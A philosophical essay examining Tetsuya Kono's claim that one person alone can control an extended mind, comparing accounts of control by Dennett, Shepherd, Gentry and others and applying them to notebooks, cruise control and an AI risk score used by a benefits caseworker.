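# Whether one person can control a technical system, and who controls a system that includes AI

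## The claim and the two theories behind it

The extended mind thesis is that tools a person relies on in the right way are part of that person's mind. In *Extended Mind and After* (2014), the philosopher Tetsuya Kono added that an extended mind is a system "which can be controlled by a human agent alone". This sole-control claim distinguishes extended minds from larger networks of people and things, where Kono thought the things may direct the people.

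Two cases mark the range of systems to which someone might apply the claim. In the first, a man with a failing memory wants to see an exhibition. He looks up the museum's address in a notebook he always carries, and walks there. In the second, which is invented, a caseworker in a benefits office has to decide whether to pay a claim for housing support. Her screen shows a risk score of 82 out of 100, which a software company's program has calculated from the claimant's file and from thousands of earlier claims. Her agency chose the score above which staff must ask for more documents, and she asks for them. The company can change the program, and the agency can change the threshold, without telling her.

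Both people act on information outside their heads. But the man wrote every line of the notebook himself, and nothing in it changes unless he changes it. The caseworker did not help produce the score and may not know how the program calculated it. It seems natural to say that the man controls his arrangement, but much less natural to say that the caseworker controls hers.

### The extended mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, start from the computer game Tetris, in which a player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. A player can turn a shape in imagination or press a button to turn it on the screen. The button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select it, and mental rotation takes about 1,000, according to calculations that Clark and Chalmers cite. Players also use the button to find out whether a shape fits at all, which is part of solving the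 problem. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a brain implant performed the same rotation, we would readily call the process thinking, so the button's location outside the skull is no reason to call the process something else. Their general rule, which became known as the parity principle, is that a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it works as a process that we would unhesitatingly call cognitive were it in the head.

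Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook, which he consults when he needs to. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Inga, whose memory is normal, also hears of the exhibition, recalls the address and goes. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people are not thinking about most of their beliefs at any given time. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and that part of his belief was therefore on paper.

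A common reply is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it. Inga could be described in the same way, as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it, but nobody describes her like this because the extra step explains nothing. Clark and Chalmers hold that it explains nothing about Otto either, because he uses his notebook as constantly as Inga uses her memory. Their answer depends on Otto's habits, since a man who opened his notebook only now and then, and doubted what he read, would not be a parallel to Inga.

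The habits therefore need spelling out, and Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, restates them as three conditions on any resource outside the body:

- The resource must be reliably available and typically invoked. Otto always carries the notebook, and does not answer "I don't know" until he has looked.
- The person must endorse the information more or less automatically, with about as much trust as he would give to a clear memory.
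- The information must be easily accessible when the person needs it.

Under these conditions, Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind, and so would a suitable brain implant. A book in a home library does not count, and other people usually do not, though in rare cases they could. Clark also excluded searching Google on a mobile device because it fails the condition of automatic endorsement. That verdict could change if people began to treat search results differently.

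The 1998 paper listed a further feature of Otto's case that Clark's three conditions omit: Otto had consciously endorsed each entry in the past, and it was there because he had endorsed it. Clark and Chalmers called this requirement arguable, since people may pick up beliefs without ever considering them. The omission matters a good deal for control, because the requirement ensures that everything in an extended mind has at some point passed through its owner's judgement. Without it, somebody else can supply the contents, provided that the owner trusts them.

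The caseworker's risk score is on her screen for every claim and she can read it at a glance, so it meets the conditions of availability and access. If she weighs it against the file each time, it fails the condition of endorsement and remains something she consults. If after several hundred claims she accepts it without a thought, it meets all three conditions. There is then a good case for counting it as part of her mind, even though she has stopped examining what it leads her to do, whereas the requirement of past endorsement would have excluded it.

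### Actor-network theory

The other theory comes from sociology. Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and others in Paris developed it from the early 1980s to explain how science and technology hold societies together. An actor-network is a set of people and things whose joint behaviour the researcher explains without assuming in advance that only the people act. Its parts are called actants, which avoids the suggestion of a person with intentions that English speakers tend to hear in "actor". Latour (1997), in *On actor-network theory*, defines an actant as something that acts, or to which others grant activity, and insists that the word implies no motive and no human being. In practice, an actant is any part of the network, living or not, that affects what happens. For example, a speed bump is an actant because drivers slow down for it.

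This vocabulary comes with a methodological rule that Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, calls generalised symmetry. Researchers may choose any vocabulary, but they must use the same one for the technical and social sides of a problem. Callon was writing about a plan to restock a French bay with scallops. A researcher who asks whether the fishermen will accept the plan must ask in the same terms whether the scallops will. The rule is meant to stop researchers from deciding at the outset which parts of a network can make a plan fail. It does not imply that scallops have opinions, and Callon claimed no special validity for the vocabulary he chose.

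The approach challenges the idea that humans control their tools. Latour (1999), in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, discusses two American slogans, that guns kill people and that people kill people, which each attribute the killing to a single cause. He argues that a person and a gun together can acquire a goal that the person did not have before. For example, someone who wanted only to injure may want to kill once they have a gun. He considers it a myth that tools are neutral and completely under human control, and also a myth that technology has a destiny no human can master. He concludes that the actants must share responsibility for the action.

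The example shows that a tool can change what its user is trying to do, but not that every tool does so significantly. Otto's notebook, for instance, seems to leave his wish to see the exhibition unchanged. Still, anyone who describes the extended mind in terms of actor-network theory, as Kono does, must also accept Latour's doubts about complete control and use "control" in a weaker sense.

Distributed cognition, a related approach, is easy to confuse with the extended mind because it also deals with people and instruments together. Heersmink (2016) explains in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* that extended mind theorists start with one person who assembles and controls the tools, while researchers in distributed cognition study thinking as the work of a whole group of people and instruments, which may have one centre, several or none.

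### What Kono claimed

Kono directed the argument at both the extended mind and a broader version of it, the socially extended mind. *The socially extended mind* (Gallagher, 2013) defends the broader version, in which institutions, norms and shared practices can help constitute a person's thinking, as notebooks and devices can. Kono did not rely on the parity principle, and accepted critics' objection that notebooks and brains work differently. Kono preferred a reading in which the parts of an extended mind can be quite different from one another, as long as they work together.

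Kono argued that defenders of both versions have trouble analysing opposition or conflict between a person and their surroundings. They tend to treat the surroundings as passive or static, and they neglect the power of non-human actants to direct and regulate the person. Kono found Latour and Callon more persuasive on all these points, and concluded that the extended mind is best understood as a special case of an actor-network. The sole-control claim comes immediately after this conclusion and appears to specify what makes the case special, much as equal sides make a rectangle a square. Kono added that to understand collective behaviour, philosophers and psychologists have to study the actor-network in which individual people find themselves.

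Clark and Chalmers call the outside parts of a mind "active" because those parts affect what a person does now. They contrast their view with an older one, on which distant facts, such as the history of a word, help to determine what a person believes without affecting the person's present actions. To show that Otto's notebook does affect his actions, they imagine a twin, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who walks to 51st Street because his notebook lists the museum there. But a thing can affect actions in this way without doing anything of its own accord. For questions of control, a passive part is one that changes only as the controller's actions and known regularities determine. The notebook is passive in this sense, even though it is active in Clark and Chalmers's sense.

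Kono's charge fits less well with what Clark and Chalmers write about other people. They suggest that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs could do for the other what the notebook does for Otto, and that a waiter, a secretary or an accountant might do the same within a narrower field. These people can disagree, forget or leave. If they really are parts of someone else's extended mind, then some extended minds have active parts, which is a problem for the sole-control claim. Kono could reply that these cases belong with the wider networks.

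Kono has the stronger argument about conflict. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. Clark later partly answered it by saying that the notebook stops being part of Otto's mind if he notices the tampering and becomes cautious. This may be one reason why extended minds look so easy to control, since a tool no longer counts as part of the mind once its user has learned to distrust it. A tool that works against its user without his noticing can still count.

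The claim's wording is also ambiguous in two ways. "Alone" could mean that one human being is enough, without help from others, or that only the human being does any controlling and the things do none. A caseworker might meet one of these conditions and not the other. The claim could also be either a definition or a finding. If Kono was defining extended minds as those that one person can control, an investigator has nothing to test, because a counterexample would show only that somebody had misclassified a system. If the claim is a finding about systems that pass tests such as Clark's, a counterexample would refute it.

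It is also unclear who the "human agent" is. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto himself is best regarded as an extended system, made up of organism and notebook together. On that view, saying that Otto controls the system means that the system controls itself. The claim is informative only if the agent is the biological person, but Clark resists treating that person, or the brain, as the final controller. He argues that the same test, applied inside the head, might shrink the mind to the frontal lobes. Kono still connected ownership with control in *My Ghost is Intertwined in the Networks* (2022), writing that people feel memos and computers to be their own because they control them.

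### Three separate questions

One question is whether the claim is true of simple tools, such as a notebook, a map or a calculator. The answer depends on what control requires, and on whether such a tool ever does anything that its user's actions and familiar regularities don't explain. If the claim is false even of these tools, because a partly extended person is never fully in control, it is unlikely to be true of other systems.

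Showing that the claim is true of notebooks would not show that it is true of AI systems. An AI system may select some of its own behaviour, and other people may design it, alter it and profit from it while it is in use. The caseworker can overrule a score but cannot decide what goes into it, and if she has come to accept scores without thinking, her power to overrule them may be only formal.

Neither answer settles who is accountable without a further argument, because people can be accountable for things they don't control. An employer, for example, may have to answer for an employee whom nobody was controlling at the time. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that AI-based tools can widen what their users are able to do as moral agents, but can also undermine users' autonomy and so reduce their responsibility. Latour's proposal to share responsibility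 among all the actants would assign some to the risk score as well. That is little help to a claimant whose housing support has stopped and who needs to know whether to complain about the caseworker's decision, the agency's threshold or the company's program.

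## What it means to control something

Whether one person can control an extended mind depends partly on what counts as control. Three devices help compare the main definitions. A thermostat switches the heating on and off to keep a room at a chosen temperature, cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed, and a camera's autofocus moves the lens until the subject is sharp. Each does work that a person would otherwise do by hand, so it is not obvious whether the person, the device or both are in control.

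### Getting a thing into the state one wants

*Extended Control Systems* (Gentry, 2020) starts from a definition that the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave in *Elbow Room* (1984). A controls B if and only if A can put B into any state in B's normal range that A wants. A lacks control to the extent that it cannot put B into a state that A wants and B could reach. Because only the normal range counts, a driver can control her car even though she cannot make it fly. A can be anything with a goal, human or not.

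By this definition, all three devices control something. The thermostat can bring the room to the temperature on its dial, and cruise control can bring the car to the speed the driver selected. With autofocus, Gentry finds a chain of control. The photographer controls the autofocus by being able to switch it on, and the autofocus controls the lens by being able to bring it into focus.

Dennett thought that control also takes some knowledge. Someone holding the joystick of a remote-controlled plane must first discover what the plane can do and which movements of the stick make it do those things. Gentry adds that the pilot doesn't need to know how the plane carries out a roll, just as a photographer can use autofocus without being able to explain it. Feedback matters too. Dennett (2019) points out that a drone pilot on the ground depends on current information about the effects of every push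 and button press.

The word "can" is the weak point of the definition. People can sometimes do something by luck that they could hardly ever repeat, and the definition does not exclude such cases.

### Control as a rate of success

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd developed an account of control that addresses this problem. In an example from *The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013), a hopeless baseball player called Frankie shuts his eyes, swings hard, intending to hit a home run, and hits one. Frankie evidently had the power to hit a home run in those exact circumstances. But if the ball had arrived an inch higher or slightly faster, he would almost certainly have missed.

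Shepherd therefore measures control by what would happen across many possible circumstances. A person possesses control, with respect to an intention and a chosen standard of success, to the degree given by a success rate:

degree of control = circumstances in which the person meets the standard ÷ all the circumstances considered

The person must have the intention and try to carry it out in each of these circumstances, which must be numerous and well chosen. In Shepherd's example, a darts player named Bill aims at the bullseye 100 times. His dart hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw must be to count as success.

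A person exercises control on a particular occasion only if three conditions are met. What they do must match their intention to some degree, that degree must be within their normal range, and the result must come about through the causal process that normally produces their successes. The last condition excludes flukes. A golfer whose ball hits a tree and bounces onto the fairway gets the result she wanted but does not control it.

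Shepherd wrote mainly about people, but accepts in *The Shape of Agency* (2021) that systems which are not agents can also have control, if goals and processes that serve those goals explain their behaviour. The measure therefore applies to the three devices. If a thermostat would keep a room within two degrees of its setting in 93 of 100 kinds of weather, its control by that standard is 0.93. If the heating fails and sunshine happens to bring the room to the right temperature, the thermostat has not exercised control, because it did not cause the warmth. Cruise control would score higher on a flat road than in the mountains, and autofocus higher in daylight than in the dark.

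These scores depend heavily on which circumstances the investigator includes. Shepherd advises stating which features vary and which stay fixed, and adding cases until further ones no longer change the result much. Investigators can still make different choices. One might hold everything outside the person constant, which tests the person's own steadiness, and another might vary the surroundings too. The same player can have a lot of control in his own pub and little elsewhere. A claim that one person can control a system therefore needs to include the conditions and how often the person must succeed.

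### When a device does part of the controlling

Gentry uses Shepherd's account to argue that control can extend beyond the body, much as Clark and Chalmers argued that the mind can. The argument begins with the distinction engineers make between open and closed loops. An ordinary toaster has an open loop because it heats the bread until its timer runs out, whatever the bread looks like. A toaster that measured the colour of the bread and adjusted the heat would have a closed loop, and would succeed in a wider range of circumstances.

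Autofocus has a closed loop. In the common type that Gentry describes, some of the light entering the camera reaches a sensor, where it forms two separate images if the subject is out of focus. The sensor compares them, calculates how far the lens has to move and sends a correction signal. It then measures again, and the whole process takes less than a second. A photographer at a 100-metre race can point and shoot while the camera keeps the runners in focus, which few people could do by turning the lens by hand.

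Gentry proposes three criteria for saying that a person's control extends into a device:

- The device processes information about the thing under control, and uses it to maintain control without further help.
- The user expects certain outputs from the device, and the expectation is reasonable given what the device is for.
- The user delegates a task to the device. The photographer's goal of taking clear pictures entails the smaller goal of focusing the lens, and engaging the autofocus transfers that smaller goal to the camera.

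These criteria sort the cases fairly well, though they are not strict necessary and sufficient conditions. Gentry's other main example is Caroline, who is driving for an hour along an empty highway that the police patrol. She doesn't want to keep checking that she is under the limit of 65 miles an hour, so she turns on cruise control. It measures the car's speed, she expects it to hold that speed, and she has handed the task over to it. A thermostat meets the criteria in the same way once somebody has set it. Otto's notebook does not meet them because it doesn't measure or adjust anything, so any control in that arrangement stays with Otto.

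A device may also change the plan. Gentry discusses a satellite navigation system that alters the route to save time. The driver's control still extends into the system if she expects such changes and they serve her purpose, but not if they are unexpected or take her somewhere quite different from where she wanted to go. This standard is generous, because a driver can expect changes without knowing what they will be.

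A critic could reply that the photographer and the camera are two interacting controllers, not one extended controller. Gentry answers by comparing them to a corporation, whose members together perform the same action as the corporation. Likewise, the photographer and camera together take focused pictures, and so does the system they form. The comparison may not persuade anyone who doubts that a camera acts. But the dispute makes little difference to the sole-control claim, because the camera does some of the controlling on either description.

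### Who sets the goal

None of these accounts requires a controller to choose its own goals, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) does. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that somebody desires, or a set of such states. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will come up whether or not anyone wants it to. An honest player can't control a lottery either, because winning is possible but not reliable.

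They call whoever sets the goal an entity, and whatever the entity uses to achieve it a system. Being in control has four requirements:

- The entity can set goals, and can replace them when they fail or no longer serve their purpose.
- The system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- The system has enough variety of response to deal with whatever disturbs it, a requirement that comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby.
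- Any subsystems have goals that fit well enough with those of the whole.

A thermostat has the loop. It also has the variety if its heater is strong enough for a blizzard and its sensor takes readings often enough. But a person chose the temperature, so Chin and colleagues conclude that the thermostat does not set and achieve goals of its own. The person is in control, and the thermostat is part of the system. The same reasoning applies to cruise control and autofocus. The conclusion does not extend to every machine, because Chin and colleagues are willing to treat AI systems as entities if their behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed.

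An entity can be in control, in this sense, of one goal and not another. Chin and colleagues write *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of *g* if it has such a system available. A delivery company may be in control of getting parcels to customers on time, but not of how each driver handles the truck, even though the driving is a step towards the delivery. Chin and colleagues set no fixed thresholds for "plausible" and "reliable", leaving them to the context and to whoever sets the goal.

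Their requirement that a controller set goals improves on Dennett's test, which a thermostat passes even though someone else chose the only state it "wants". But their definition leaves out the thing being controlled. It covers whether people can get what they want, not whether they can steer a particular object. In their example, a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook will stay hungry. Kono's claim is about steering a particular system, so it also needs Dennett's B, the thing being controlled. Combining the two accounts gives a definition that suits Kono's claim, which is that to control something is to be able to set a goal for it and reliably bring it into the desired state. By that definition, the person who sets the thermostat controls the room's temperature, although the thermostat makes nearly all the adjustments.

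### What falls short of control

A person can cause the result they intended without being in control. Shepherd borrows the case of a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over. His intention caused the result he wanted, but he was not in control of his hand.

Influence is weaker than control because it can change a thing without determining its final state. In a forum post, tsvibt (2022) imagines a house with the thermostat at 90 degrees Fahrenheit and an air conditioner running in the window. The air conditioner makes the furnace work harder, but the room still gets hot. Influence can become control if it is reliable enough. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that offers its drivers a bonus for meeting a target. The company doesn't drive the vehicles, but if the bonus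 reliably produces punctual deliveries, the company controls punctuality.

A person can watch something closely without controlling it. *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, 2014) describes a security guard who spends all night at the entrance to a bank while thieves rob it from underneath. The guard was busy with the activity of controlling but had no real control. A caseworker who reads every risk score could be in a similar position if she has no way to notice a wrong one.

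Control also does not follow from owning a thing or having made it. The delivery company owns its trucks, but the driver steers them on the road. The driver did not build the brakes or the transmission. Chin and colleagues note that he can only use them, check them and report them when they fail. That is normally enough for him to control the truck, though his control depends on other people's earlier work.

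It is less clear whether the power to stop something counts as control. A passenger who can pull a train's emergency handle can stop the train but cannot choose its speed or destination, so the passenger can put it into only one of the states that Dennett's definition covers. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio ask whether control requires the power to stop something at all. In their example, the lights in a university corridor switch on automatically and have no off button. They think the staff still control the lights if they decided to introduce them at a department meeting and could decide to remove them at another. But they think a political leader who approved autonomous military drones and cannot shut them down does not control them, although she may still be responsible for what they do. Time may explain part of the difference, because nobody is harmed if the lights stay on until the next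 meeting, whereas a drone may kill someone before any committee can reverse the decision to approve it.

### Three meanings of "alone"

The word "alone" in Kono's claim might mean any of the following:

- Exclusive control: nobody else has control of the thing.
- Sufficient control: while other people behave as they ordinarily do, one person's actions are enough to bring about the state wanted.
- Independent control: one person's actions would be enough even if other people withheld their cooperation.

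A woman driving alone to work in an ordinary car shows how these differ. Her control is exclusive because nobody else can steer the car. It is sufficient because, in normal traffic, her driving is enough to get her there. But it isn't independent, because she relies on hundreds of strangers to stop at red lights and keep to their side of the road. If they stopped doing so, she couldn't reliably get to work, however well she drove.

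In a driving-school car with a second brake pedal for the instructor, either the learner or the instructor can stop the car, whatever the other does. The learner's control over stopping is therefore sufficient and independent, but not exclusive. The instructor has control of the brakes even if she never touches her pedal, because control is an ability.

A person can also have exclusive control without sufficient control. Suppose a car is stuck in a snowdrift, and the driver steers while two passers-by push wherever he tells them to. Only he decides where the car goes and only he can turn the wheels, but he cannot get the car out without them.

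Independent control implies sufficient control, because a person who would succeed without anyone's cooperation would also succeed with it. This is the only implication among the three kinds of control. Whether a person has control may also depend on the goal. For example, a truck driver whose employer sets the route can have exclusive control of the steering but very little say over the destination.

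When Caroline turns on cruise control, no other person gains control of her speed, but whether she remains the only controller depends on the definition. Under Dennett's, Gentry's and Shepherd's accounts, the cruise control is also a controller. Under Chin and colleagues' account, Caroline is still the only one, because the device does not set goals. An argument for the sole-control claim could therefore succeed under one definition and fail under another, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

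### Delegation and the control paradox

People often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear that the machines are taking control away from them. Di Nucci (2020) names this problem in *The Control Paradox*. The fear has some basis, since a photographer who turns on autofocus to control the sharpness of her pictures stops turning the lens herself, giving up one kind of control to gain another.

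In their earlier chapter, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio called this sort of delegation only superficially paradoxical. They argue that control is a capacity, whereas controlling is an activity, and that people can have more of the capacity while doing less of the activity. A good tennis player no longer looks at her racket, because she has become better at hitting the ball. Staff with automatic corridor lights no longer use a switch, but they control their energy use better because nobody can forget to turn the lights off. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio make a strong claim, that delegation may increase control, and a weaker one, that it need not reduce control. Either would show that delegating is not the same as losing control.

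Shepherd distinguishes direct from indirect control, adapting the distinction from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A person controls something indirectly if she brings it about by controlling something else that does not include it, and directly if she can bring it about without doing this. A photographer who uses autofocus controls the sharpness of the picture indirectly, by controlling the camera's settings and aim.

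How directly a person controls something is separate from how much control they have. In a case that Shepherd takes from Mele, a man presses a key that sometimes fails, at random, to go down fully, so he controls the key directly but not completely. Indirect control has more steps, and so more chances to fail, but Shepherd argues that it need not be weaker overall. Suppose that a photographer focusing by hand gets a sharp picture of a sprinter 60 per cent of the time. With autofocus, she aims and sets the camera correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the camera then succeeds in 95 per cent of those cases. She therefore succeeds 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent, of the time, which gives her much more control over the result even though she no longer controls the focus directly.

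Indirect control therefore answers the paradox as a logical puzzle, since she gains something different from what she loses. But it doesn't show that delegation increases control in any particular case. If the camera succeeded only half the time, she would have given up direct control for nothing. People may also delegate for reasons unrelated to success, such as market pressure, which Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio mention. Delegating can also help with one goal and hurt another, as when the camera takes a sharp picture of the wrong runner.

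The answer also requires the person to keep what Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio call overall control of the system she has delegated to. If university administrators had installed the automatic lights and the staff had no say, the staff would not control them, even if the lights suited everyone. The same point follows from the first requirement of Chin and colleagues, since someone who can no longer change the goal has lost control even if the system still achieves the old one.

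Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio accept that direct, conscious control is sometimes better, such as when the routine guiding the delegated behaviour may conflict with the person's general goals, or when an outsider might take over the behaviour and turn it against her. Caroline's goals would conflict with the routine if her highway iced over. Cruise control would hold the car at its set speed, but her wider aim would be to stay on the road, so she would do better to work the pedals herself.

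## The argument that one person can control an extended mind

Kono's abstract for *CFS Lecture by Tetsuya Kono*, a talk at the University of Copenhagen, includes the sole-control claim but gives no separate argument for it. But Kono's complaint that extended mind theorists assume passive surroundings and neglect opposition suggests one. That assumption may be a fault in a general theory of people and their surroundings but still be accurate when the surroundings are a notebook or a cane.

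### The argument in five steps

One way to fill in the reasoning is as follows:

1. A tool is part of a person's mind only if the person can rely on it without scrutinising what it provides.
2. A person can rely on something in this way only if it does not oppose them.
3. A system that consists of one person and parts that do not oppose them has one centre, which is the person.
4. Whoever is at the centre of such a system can control it.
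5. Therefore, one human agent alone can control an extended mind.

The conclusion is Kono's. The first premise restates Clark's condition of automatic endorsement, which Kono adopted. The other three premises are a reconstruction. The one about opposition comes from Kono's complaint, and the two about the centre draw on other writers.

The premise about scrutiny seems right for Otto, whose notebook would hardly work as a memory if he had to verify every entry. But people can distrust parts of their own minds. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on a philosophy blog, imagines a man called Dotto who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, even though they are always right. His memory for names is surely still part of his mind. Clark meant the condition to apply only to resources outside the body, so Dotto's case does not refute the premise, but it raises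 the question of why a notebook should need more trust than a memory does. One answer is that we have no other reason to count a notebook as part of Otto.

The premise about opposition is false as stated, because Otto can rely on a notebook entry that works against him if he doesn't notice. A weaker premise is that he cannot keep relying on a tool that openly works against him. That premise still allows for hidden conflict, including conflict that designers create by building a tool to exploit its users.

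The step from harmony to a single centre is also uncertain, because a part can act on its own without opposing anyone. If a loyal secretary decides which meetings her employer attends, he is no longer the only person running his diary. Being at the centre of a system also does not guarantee control of it. Every call in an old telephone exchange passed through the operator, but the callers decided who spoke to whom.

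The argument would be stronger if it required the parts of an extended mind to be passive, like a notebook that only Otto writes in. But then the link with trust would be hard to defend, since people automatically trust many things that are not passive.

### Why a large ship does not feel like part of the body

Kono's 2022 paper suggests another route to the claim, through the feeling that a tool is one's own. Kono distinguishes four relations between a human body and a machine:

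- In cyborganization, the machine is inside the body, like a cochlear implant or a mechanical heart. The body's boundary stays where it was.
- In functional cyborganization, the machine is removable but moves with the body. A driver feels the edges of the car as if they were her own, and can judge whether it will fit down an alley.
- In remote cyborganization, the same thing happens at a distance, as when a surgeon operates online or someone explores the ocean floor with a robot.
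- In tool manipulation, the person works the machine as an object. Kono's examples are large ships, computers and smartphones.

Whether a machine outside the body feels like part of it depends on movement and feedback. A tennis racket feels like an extension of the arm while the player is swinging it, but not while she is just holding it or has it in her bag. A helmsman's movements are only weakly linked to those of a large ship, and he feels too little of what is happening to the hull, so the ship remains an object that he steers. Even a distant deep-sea robot can feel like part of its operator if its movements and the sensations it sends back are synchronized with the operator's body. A computer doesn't move with its user in this way, so although she may be unable to do a calculation without it, it never feels like part of her body.

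Like the ship, notes and memory disks do not feel like parts of the body, though people need them to remember. People still feel that these things are theirs, and Kono, following philosophers such as William James, traces that feeling to control. On this account, people own the mental activities of an extended mind when they can successfully use its outer parts, such as maps and notes, for some purpose. A thing can therefore be part of someone's mind without feeling like part of her body.

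This makes the sole-control claim more plausible, but feelings of ownership are poor evidence of control. In the rubber hand illusion, which Kono mentions, an experimenter touches a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand, and the person feels the touch in the rubber hand but has no power to move it. A mechanical heart is more thoroughly part of its wearer than any notebook, yet the wearer cannot simply decide how fast it beats. Conversely, a helmsman may steer a ship very well without ever feeling that it is part of him.

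The argument also has a logical gap. Kono explains why people feel that the things they control are theirs, but the sole-control claim requires the converse, that people control whatever is part of their minds.

### The person as the centre and the only agent

The work of the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who developed the study of distributed cognition, supports the premises about the centre. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) observes that extended mind theorists assume the mind extends from a centre, which is the organism or its brain. Researchers in distributed cognition instead look for the places where information flows most densely. Hutchins accepts that when the system is no larger than a person and her immediate tools, her brain may rightly count as its centre.

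Heersmink goes further, calling the person in such theories the "center, controller and assembler" of the system. "Controller" is the important word for Kono, since a dense flow of information shows where information passes but not who decides what happens. But Heersmink's phrase describes what the theorists assume. It shows that the sole-control claim fits their theory without showing that people really control their tools.

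Heersmink also gives a reason for the assumption. Otto uses information he wrote down himself to achieve his own goals, whereas a large scientific laboratory may have no central person whose intentions the whole system carries out. This is a good reason in Otto's case, but it depends on Otto having written the notebook himself.

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere asked which parts of a system have agency. His main example was the Hubble Space Telescope, whose pictures depend on detectors, computers, relay satellites and a team of people. *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (Giere, 2003) treats all of this as one distributed cognitive system, but sees no need to attribute a distributed mind to it, and concludes that the agency involved is ordinary human agency. *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2006) repeats that the humans are the only sources of agency,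 and denies agency to the system as a whole. Vaesen's *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition* discusses another of Giere's examples, a person with a desktop computer. Together they can multiply ten-digit numbers faster than the person could alone, but it would be odd to say that the pair regretted forgetting the answer.

If Giere is right, a system of one person and her tools contains no rival agent. This supports the claim that she alone controls the system, at least if, as Chin and colleagues think, only something that sets goals can be in control. But she may still be unable to get what she wants from the tools.

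Kono meant the claim to cover socially extended minds, which include other people, and Giere's view counts against it there too. *Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central* argues that if minds extend to artefacts in individual tasks, they extend to other people in collective ones. On Giere's view, each of those people is a separate source of agency. Kono wrote in 2022 that when someone with Alzheimer's disease gets home with the help of a map, a memo and his neighbours, his memory literally exists in all of them. But the neighbours could refuse to help him.

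Vaesen objects that Giere has given up distributed cognition without admitting it. The telescope's work is to capture data, send it to Earth, make it readable to people, and turn it into knowledge. If only humans can know things, a scientist carries out the last step in her own head, and that step is the entire purpose of the system. The telescope then looks like a separate system that supplies her with data. A similar objection applies to Kono. The more completely Otto is in control, the more his notebook looks like something he consults rather than part of his mind.

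Giere's *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* replies that Vaesen misinterprets the parity principle. It also rejects the principle itself, and maintains that scientific cognition can centre on humans without being confined to them. Kono, who did not rely on the parity principle either, could likewise say that Otto's cognition centres on Otto without being confined to him, just as a cyclist does all the steering while the bicycle helps carry her.

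The philosopher Barbara Tomczyk argues that even if a person's thinking extends to an artefact, autonomous agency never does, so only the person decides what to do. To be autonomous, an agent must experience herself as the source of her actions and have access to what she intends, and Tomczyk holds that both depend on consciousness. She then borrows an argument from Chalmers that consciousness does not extend beyond the brain. The argument assumes that information is conscious only if it is directly available for the overall control of behaviour. Information in a notebook such as Otto's is available only indirectly, because it must travel from the page through the eye and the visual cortex to the places in the brain where control occurs.

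Tomczyk also discusses wheelchairs that people drive with brain signals. Suppose a user intends to move and the device detects the intention, but a fault then causes the device to take over. By chance, it moves the chair just as the user intended. Tomczyk shares the intuition that moving the chair was not the user's action. On Shepherd's account, the user did not exercise control either, because the result did not come about through the process that normally produces the user's successes.

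Tomczyk reports that Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza take the opposite view, that a deeply integrated device is part of the agent and so is no longer an external threat to the agent's self-control. Tomczyk answers that the device becomes part of a person's thinking only after she has consciously decided to adopt it, and that she still makes the decisions afterwards. Heersmink is closer to Farina and Lavazza. People do not regard the prefrontal cortex as the whole agent merely because intentions arise there, since it takes a body to act on them. Heersmink argues that a blind man's cane and Otto's notebook, which their users no longer have to think about, belong to the agent for the same reason.

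The claim that one person has sole control fits better with Tomczyk's and Giere's views, because the claim is informative only if the agent does not include the notebook. But even a person who makes every decision may be unable to carry them out.

### Four tools and three meanings of "alone"

A person can control one thing about a tool and not another, so each test of control must specify a goal. A blind man wants his white cane to find the kerb. Otto wants his notebook to contain the addresses he has chosen to record, and he wants to find them there when he needs them. A driver wants her satellite navigation system to guide her to the museum. The table shows whether each person's control is exclusive (nobody else has any), sufficient (enough to achieve the goal in ordinary conditions) and independent (enough to achieve it without others' cooperation).

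| Tool | Exclusive | Sufficient | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cane | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone interferes |
| Notebook that only Otto writes in | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone interferes |
| Notebook that someone else regularly edits | No | No, if the edits undo Otto's | No |
| Satellite navigation | No | Usually | No |

The cane is the easiest case. Only the man moves it, and his movements are enough to find the kerb without anyone's help, as long as nobody takes the cane from him. If leaving him alone counts as cooperation, then nobody has independent control of any tool, and Kono's claim is trivially false on that reading. His control also depends on the goal, since he can find the kerb by himself but relies on drivers to cross the road safely.

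Otto's own notebook is a similar case. He can make mistakes in it, as Clark and Chalmers's Twin Otto did when he wrote that the museum was on 51st Street. His control of the notebook is therefore imperfect, but it is still exclusive, because nobody else has any.

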